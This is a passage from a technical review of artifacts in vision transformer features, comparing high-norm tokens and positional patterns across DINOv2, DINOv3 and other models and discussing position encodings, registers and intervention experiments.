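The models compared above also differ in size. Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether size matters, but both can be right because they describe different phenomena. Darcet and colleagues reported that DINOv2 develops artifacts only if the model is large and trains for long enough. They studied a small number of tokens with extremely high norms, whose positions depend mostly on what the image shows. Yang and colleagues saw similar patterns across DINOv2 models from Small to Large and concluded that artifacts are not confined to certain sizes. Their finding concerns positional patterns, which cover the whole grid and stay in place when the image changes.

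### Where high-norm tokens appear

In the giant DINOv2, a 40-layer model about 13 times the size of Base, most patch vectors have a length below 100, but Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% are longer than 150. These long vectors begin to stand out around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

High-norm tokens tend to appear where a patch closely resembles its four neighbours, as in a clear sky. Such a patch adds little information, and Darcet and colleagues propose that the model reuses its vector to store information about the whole image. As evidence, they report that a classifier given one high-norm token identified the aircraft type in 79.1% of photographs, compared with 17.1% for one normal token. High-norm tokens also hold less information about their own location, whereas a positional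 pattern would make them hold more. A linear classifier found the exact position of 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones.

Size alone does not determine whether a model has high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in the small DeiT III and in the Base version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but not in DINO or the Base DINOv2. The Base OpenCLIP had about as many high-norm tokens as the much larger Huge version, or more.

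Baxevanakis and colleagues also warn against identifying high-norm tokens from attention maps, which show how much weight the class token puts on each patch. In the Large DINOv2 model, they found patches that dominate the attention map even though their vectors are of ordinary length. This seems to conflict with Darcet and colleagues' finding that the Large model has high-norm tokens. The two groups may have tested different versions of the model, since Darcet and colleagues trained some of their own models and Baxevanakis and colleagues used public ones.

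### The same direction in different places

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, studied high-norm tokens in the giant DINOv2 on 500 ImageNet photographs. The high-norm tokens had an average length of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal tokens. They also all pointed in nearly the same direction. Within an image, the average angle between two high-norm tokens was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between any two patches. When the researchers averaged the high-norm tokens of each image, the averages for different images were only 5.5 degrees apart.

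The patches where this vector appears change with the image, so it is not a positional pattern. It is easy to confuse with one because its direction is almost the same in every image.

Wang and colleagues could predict the direction from the model's weights alone. They approximated each layer by a matrix $E_i$. To do this they assumed that the image has only one patch, which makes attention linear, ignored the rescaling in layer normalisation, and fitted a linear map to the MLP's output on 100,000 random inputs. The effect of all layers up to layer $i$ is then

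$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

Multiplying by $G_i$ stretches vectors most along one output direction, its leading left singular vector. From about layer 20 on, this vector is very close to the direction of the observed high-norm tokens. The calculation does not explain which patches become high-norm tokens, since the same matrix applies to every patch.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens contain hardly any information about the image, which contradicts Darcet and colleagues. But the small angles leave room for such information. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by

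$$2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42$$

which is almost three quarters of the entire length of a normal token. A classifier can ignore what the high-norm tokens have in common and use the difference.

### Telling the two apart

A check for whether an artifact consists of high-norm tokens or belongs to a positional pattern needs a few hundred unrelated images of the same size:

1. Compute the length of every patch vector before the final layer normalisation and plot a histogram. High-norm tokens form a separate group far to the right.
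2. Choose a cutoff in the gap between the groups. For each grid location, compute the share of images in which the vector there exceeds it.
3. Leave out the vectors above the cutoff and compute the positional means from the rest. Whatever recurs at fixed locations is not due to high-norm tokens.

The final normalisation rescales all vectors to similar lengths, so the first step can miss high-norm tokens. Yang and colleagues define features as the output of that normalisation, and report that the artifacts in small and Base models do not have extreme lengths. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured lengths before the normalisation and still found no high-norm tokens in the Base DINOv2, which supports Yang and colleagues' observation for that model.

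The cutoff should not be a fixed percentage, because that would label some vectors as outliers even in a model with no high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues use such a cutoff in some of their tests, classifying the longest 2% of vectors as outliers.

Darcet and colleagues mapped how often the token at each location had a high norm in the official DINOv2. The shares varied by location and were above 20% at some. This falls between a fixed lattice of high-norm tokens, which would give shares of 100% at some locations and 0% at the others, and the even shares expected if only content mattered and all content were equally common everywhere. High-norm tokens were more common near the border, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to photographer bias, since the edges of a photograph often show plain background.

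The map also had vertical stripes, which photographer bias cannot explain. Darcet and colleagues traced them to the position vectors. During training, DINOv2 shrinks its 16 × 16 grid of position vectors to 7 × 7. The original code did this without antialiasing, a smoothing step that gives all the original values a similar influence on the result. Some position vectors therefore received much larger training updates than others, in a similar striped pattern. When they trained models with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared. So position encoding can influence where high-norm tokens appear, and these tokens can contribute a little to the positional means.

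The third step matters because a few very long vectors can outweigh all the others. At the lengths Wang and colleagues measured, 2.37% of tokens would account for about 58% of the total squared length of the vectors in the giant DINOv2:

$$\frac{0.0237 \times 434^2}{0.0237 \times 434^2 + 0.9763 \times 57.6^2} \approx 0.58$$

Including them could roughly halve the variance share of position, even if the pattern in the other patches were unchanged.

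### What registers leave in place

Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with four register tokens each, to give the models scratch space outside the patch grid. The high-norm tokens then disappeared from the grid. In DINOv2, the researchers found extreme norms only among the registers, which had taken over the role of the high-norm tokens.

Registers do not remove positional information. In another of Darcet and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier correctly predicted the exact position of 66.3% of normal patches in a model without registers and 65.8% of all patches in a model with them. The small DINOv2 model that scored 0.86 on Pawlowsky and colleagues' coordinate probe also has registers.

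Yang and colleagues still saw weak artifacts in the Base DINOv2 model with registers. Their denoiser raised that model's segmentation score on ADE20K from 48.2 to 49.3, nearly as large a gain as for the model without registers (47.3 to 48.7). Part of each gain may come from the denoiser's extra trained layer rather than from removing a positional pattern.

Registers seem to help the Large DINOv2 more than the Base one. Both groups tested this with LOST, which finds objects without labels. Its score is the percentage of images in which the predicted box sufficiently overlaps a real object's box. The table gives scores on the VOC2007 photographs.

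| DINOv2 model | Plain | With registers | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Darcet and colleagues | 35.3 | 55.4 | – |
| Base, Yang and colleagues | 30.8 | 38.0 | 58.0 |

One would expect these scores if high-norm tokens cause most of the trouble in the Large model and positional artifacts cause most of it in the Base model. However, the comparison is only suggestive because the two models were trained on different image collections and the groups gave LOST different inputs (keys in one case, the lengths of patch features in the other).

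Newer methods remove high-norm tokens without retraining the whole model. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a small set of weights on 30,000 images, which takes about six hours on one graphics processor. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to find the neurons that create high-norm tokens and edit those neurons' activations. With either method, researchers could measure one model's positional pattern before and after removing its high-norm tokens, which would be a cleaner test than comparing separately trained models.

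### Small, Base and Large compared

Few studies measure positional patterns at more than one model size. The table lists Pawlowsky and colleagues' coordinate-probe scores and the gains in point matching that Cuttano and colleagues got by removing the noise directions from DINOv3.

| Model and measurement | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, probe score on micrographs | 0.66 | 0.71 | – |
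| DINO, probe score on noise | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| DINOv2, probe score on micrographs | 0.86 | 0.76 | – |
| DINOv2, probe score on noise | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| DINOv3, gain in matching score at threshold 0.20 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 2.2 |

On micrographs, the probe score rises by 0.05 with model size in DINO and falls by 0.10 in DINOv2. The rise is within the variation between repeated measurements of one model. The fall is larger, but on noise images the two sizes score the same in both families.

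The probe's score can also depend on the number of feature dimensions, which is 768 in Base models and 384 in Small ones. In the made-up model from the previous section, with 50 training patches, a ramp with a variance of 17 would score 0.86 with 384 dimensions and 0.74 with 768, which is close to the drop in DINOv2. If the ramp instead kept the same share of the total variance, the scores would be nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.88. The ramp in the Base model may therefore have the same variance as in the Small one but make up a smaller share of the total.

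DINOv3 shows no steady trend with size either, because removing the noise directions helps the Base model most at every threshold. Before they are removed, Base matches no better than Small at threshold 0.20. Afterwards the scores rise with size, so position seems to have lowered the Base model's scores in particular. Hu and colleagues' gains with a blank input are also largest for Base, but the order of Small and Large is reversed, so the difference between those two is probably not meaningful.

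Cuttano and colleagues do not report how many directions they removed at each size, so some of the differences could come from how much of each model's features they deleted.

### Evidence from giant models

Neither of these comparisons includes a giant model. The closest measurement comes from Darcet and colleagues' location classifier, which appears to use the giant DINOv2. For normal tokens, it was right 41.7% of the time and off by 0.79 patches on average. In Baxevanakis and colleagues' version of the test, the classifier for the small DINOv2 was right 28% of the time and off by 1.07 patches on average, so position looks easier to decode in the giant model.

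That difference is weak evidence of a stronger pattern. The giant model's features have 1,536 dimensions, so its classifier has four times as many weights per location as the small model's. Accuracy also depends on the number of locations to choose from, which may differ between the two experiments. Darcet and colleagues' accuracies for normal patches range from 41.7% to 66.3% between experiments, a wider gap than that between the small and giant models.

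The published numbers therefore show no consistent relationship between model size and positional patterns. They cover only two or three sizes per family, and the models of different sizes are not independent of one another. Meta trained the released Small, Base and Large DINOv2 models by distillation, teaching them to reproduce the giant model's outputs. A positional pattern in the small model could therefore have been copied from the giant one, just as EVA-02's artifacts may come from CLIP. The smaller DINOv3 models likewise learned from a model with 7 billion parameters.

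A proper test would require training every model size from scratch on the same images and applying the same probe to each, with the features reduced to the same number of dimensions. Darcet and colleagues covered a suitable range of six sizes, from Tiny to giant, but compared only the lengths of the feature vectors.

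## Tests of position encoding as the cause

Most of the evidence so far is observational. Mizrahi and colleagues, for instance, attribute artifacts in plain areas to position encoding, but they did not change the encoding to see whether the artifacts went away. An intervention makes that change while keeping as much else as possible the same.

A plain vision transformer without a position encoding cannot produce a pattern tied to location, so that point needs no experiment. It remains open whether the artifacts that researchers see are tied to location, and how much their strength depends on the type of encoding.

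### Training without position vectors

Yang and colleagues trained a DINOv2 model without position vectors and showed its feature maps next to those of the standard model. Its maps lacked the artifacts seen in the standard model's maps. The comparison is visual, with no score for either model.

Without position vectors, the new model could not produce a fixed pattern, but it could in principle have formed other artifacts, such as high-norm tokens. No other artifacts remained, which suggests that the artifacts in the standard model depend on position. The result is not conclusive, because a model trained without position vectors may also learn features that differ in other ways, and some of those differences could make its maps look cleaner.

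Yang and colleagues call position vectors the primary source of the artifacts in their main text, but write in the appendix that the underlying reason remains unclear, because they found artifacts with every type of encoding they examined. They suggested trying RoPE and ALiBi, but DINOv3 has since shown that RoPE does not prevent a positional pattern.

### Changing positions at test time

Another intervention takes less compute because it changes only the positions and not the trained weights. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models in *Geometry without Position?*. In one test they used stereo pairs, which show the same scene from two side-by-side viewpoints. Most matching points in these pairs lie less than a patch apart. They looked for each patch's match in the other image and measured the error in pixels.

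For DINOv2, setting the position vectors to zero raised the average error from 12.6 to 38.1 pixels. That increase is hard to interpret because the network was never trained on such input. Shuffling the position vectors among the patches gives a better comparison. The error was 65.3 pixels when the two images had different random orders, but only 9.9 when they had the same one. The positions are equally wrong in both cases, so disruption alone cannot explain the gap. DINOv2's output must depend heavily on which position vector a patch receives.

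In another test, Shi and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from one photograph, so that the same pixels appeared at different grid locations. They compared the features of the shared area before and after giving the shared pixels the same position index in both crops. The table shows the average cosine similarity at the largest of three offsets.

| Model | Encoding | Original positions | Matched positions |
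|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Learned | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DINOv3 | RoPE | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Supervised ViT | Learned | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| DeiT | Learned | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | Learned | 0.67 | 0.87 |

All five models improve, so some of the difference between the crops came from position rather than from their surroundings. The large gain for DINOv3 is surprising because RoPE uses only the offsets between patches, and moving every patch by the same amount leaves those offsets unchanged. Either the new indices also changed some offsets, or absolute position enters DINOv3 through something other than RoPE.

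Shi and colleagues point out that such tests show what a trained model depends on, but not how it would have turned out with a different encoding. Finding that out requires further training.

### Replacing the encoding with ALiBi

Pawlowsky and colleagues first tried to make DINOv2's learned position vectors more uniform without training, by tiling or zooming them. The features got worse or kept their edge effects. They then set the vectors to zero, added ALiBi to every attention layer and fine-tuned the network to reproduce the original model's features on COCO-Stuff photographs. Fine-tuning took 15 passes through the data at 224 pixels and five at 518.

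With ALiBi, the coordinate-probe score on micrographs fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for the small DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3 Small+. On white noise, the ALiBi versions scored −0.91 and −0.94, far worse than guessing the centre. On texture photographs, they still scored 0.26 and 0.17. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that gradients in the photographs may explain these positive scores. If so, image content also contributed to the original models' texture scores.

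The fine-tuned network was trained to match the original model's biased output, but it did not reproduce the bias because this version of ALiBi joins opposite edges of the image, which makes all locations equivalent. Shifting the image by whole patches, with wraparound, then shifts the features and changes nothing else, so the network cannot represent a fixed pattern even when its target contains one.

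The ALiBi models' low scores were predictable. But these models processed the same micrographs as the original models, so gradients in the images are unlikely to have produced the original high scores.

The PCA map of the ALiBi version of DINOv2 still shows bars for an all-zero image, although exact arithmetic would give a flat map. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that the bars come from rounding errors that build up from layer to layer, and the bars disappeared when they added random noise to the distances. PCA maps stretch any variation to the full range of colours, so even tiny errors can look like a strong pattern.

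Long-range gradients also returned when each attention head could learn its own slope $m$. This is harder to explain, since joining both pairs of edges rules out a fixed pattern at any slope. The gradients could come from image content or rounding errors. Or perhaps only one pair of edges is joined, as the word "cylindrical" in the paper's introduction implies, which would allow a pattern in the other direction.

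### The sinusoidal control

The score might have dropped with any new encoding, not just ALiBi. Removing a model's position encoding is a drastic change, and 20 passes through a modest dataset may be too few for the model to relearn the bias.

To check this, Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated the procedure on DINOv2 with the same target and training settings, but used fixed sine-cosine vectors instead of ALiBi. These vectors give every location its own label. The positional pattern came back. They also fine-tuned a version with no position encoding. The last column of the table gives the segmentation score (mIoU) of a linear classifier on VOC2012.

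| Encoding of DINOv2 | Positional pattern | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors (original) | Present | 0.762 |
| Sine-cosine vectors | Relearned | – |
| ALiBi | Mostly gone | 0.769 |
| None | Gone | 0.757 |

The control shows that fine-tuning can restore the pattern when the encoding permits it. The ALiBi model also scored as well as the original on segmentation, which makes damage to the features an even less likely explanation. The model without an encoding scored nearly as well, but it could not distinguish a cat's white shoulder from a white background because the patches look the same.

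The evidence for the control consists only of PCA maps, without a probe score, and there is no matching control for DINOv3.

Pawlowsky and colleagues also set the four most positional channels of the training target to zero, so the ALiBi models never had to reproduce the strongest ramps. This cannot account for most of the drop, because the sine-cosine model had the same altered target and still relearned the pattern, and zeroing these channels in DINOv2 itself barely lowers its probe score. However, Pawlowsky and colleagues report that the change reduced weak long-range biases that otherwise re-emerged, so the published ALiBi scores reflect both the new encoding and the altered target. Probing an ALiBi model trained on the unaltered target would separate the two effects.

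### A one-layer test

To find out which encodings permit a ramp, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer with 4 heads and 32 feature dimensions. They gave it one fixed 32 × 32 array of random numbers and trained it to output each location's horizontal and vertical coordinates. After 5,000 training steps, the layer could do this with learned vectors, sine-cosine vectors, and one- or two-dimensional RoPE, but not with ALiBi or when it had no encoding.

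Because the input never changed, a layer with enough capacity could have memorised which random values belonged to which location. The failure without an encoding indicates that this layer could not.

However, the fixed input makes the success of RoPE less conclusive. With RoPE, the layer could use an unusual random value as a reference point and compute each patch's offset from it. The resulting ramp would depend on that input, so it would not be a positional pattern, which has to appear with any input. Drawing a new random array at every training step and testing on arrays the layer has never seen would remove this shortcut.

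### Two explanations for DINOv3

DINOv3 has a stronger positional pattern than DINOv2, although its RoPE encoding uses only relative positions. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that RoPE causes this through its slow rotations and its presence in every layer.

A real model contains a landmark that is the same for every image, the class token. Suppose that the model rotates the patches but not the class token. For one pair of query and key components, a patch at horizontal coordinate $u$ then gives the class token the score

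$$s(u) = C\cos(\omega u + \varphi)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation, and $C$ and $\varphi$ depend on the query and key. If $u$ runs from −1 to 1, with $\omega = 30°$, $\varphi = 90°$ and $C = 2$, the score falls steadily from 1 at the left edge to −1 at the right. Before normalisation, the class token's weight is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large on the left as on the right. The class token's value vector then enters the patch features as a ramp. A fast rotation would produce stripes instead.

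DINOv3's training randomly rescales coordinates by stretching or shrinking the coordinate box around its centre. A patch on the left still always has a negative coordinate, so the rescaling does not prevent image-independent positional patterns.

How the pattern changes with depth fits this explanation. Pawlowsky and colleagues probed single channels layer by layer and found that positional information in DINOv2 was spread over many channels at first and then diminished, while in DINOv3 it increased with depth. Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the early layers of other RoPE models, and the later layers rebuilt much of the lost spatial structure. RoPE can therefore supply position again at every layer, whereas learned vectors are added only once.

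EVA-02 is the main counterexample. It also applies RoPE in every layer, yet its probe score is close to zero.

Cuttano and colleagues propose a different cause, Gram anchoring, the penalty that ties patch similarities to those in an earlier checkpoint:

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\|^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the current model's patch features, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ are the checkpoint's. Cuttano and colleagues hypothesize that keeping these similarities stable also strengthens links between features and absolute location, especially where the image has little content. In their supplement, they add the change of position encoding as another possible cause.

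Gram anchoring alone is unlikely to create a fixed pattern. Reversing a ramp in one image changes the sign of that component in every patch, which leaves $X_S X_S^\top$ unchanged. Gram anchoring can therefore preserve or strengthen a ramp that the checkpoint already has, but it does not favour the same direction in every image. Meta applied it only to the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, after a million training steps, and not while distilling the smaller models from it. The Small, Base and Large models in the published tests could have acquired its effects only from their teacher.

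The decisive experiment would train four models that differ only in whether they use learned vectors or RoPE and whether they are trained with Gram anchoring. If RoPE is the cause, both RoPE models should have a stronger pattern than the other two. If Gram anchoring is the cause, the pattern should be stronger in both models trained with it, including the one with learned vectors. A strong pattern only in the model with both RoPE and Gram anchoring would mean that they act together.

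Measuring how much of the feature variance position explains in checkpoints of the largest DINOv3 would take far less compute. If the pattern was already strong before Gram anchoring began, that would count against Gram anchoring as the cause, while a sudden rise afterwards would support it. Switching off the rotations in the finished model could not distinguish between the two explanations. The pattern would disappear under either one, because Gram anchoring can act only on positional information that the encoding supplies.

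### The same encoding with different results

The type of encoding does not determine the strength of the pattern. DINO, DINOv2, DeiT and CLIP all have learned position vectors, but DeiT and CLIP score far lower on the probe. Among the RoPE models, EVA-02 and DINOv3 score at opposite ends of the scale. An encoding that can represent absolute location makes a positional pattern possible, and training appears to determine how much of it remains in the output.

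Position vectors can still influence a model's output when the probe score is low. In the stereo test by Shi and colleagues, CLIP's error was 19.2 pixels when both images had the same shuffled position vectors and 66.8 pixels when the orders differed. DeiT's errors were 10.4 and 66.9 pixels. The output of both models therefore still depends strongly on the position vectors. A fine lattice, for example, could produce this dependence without raising the probe score.
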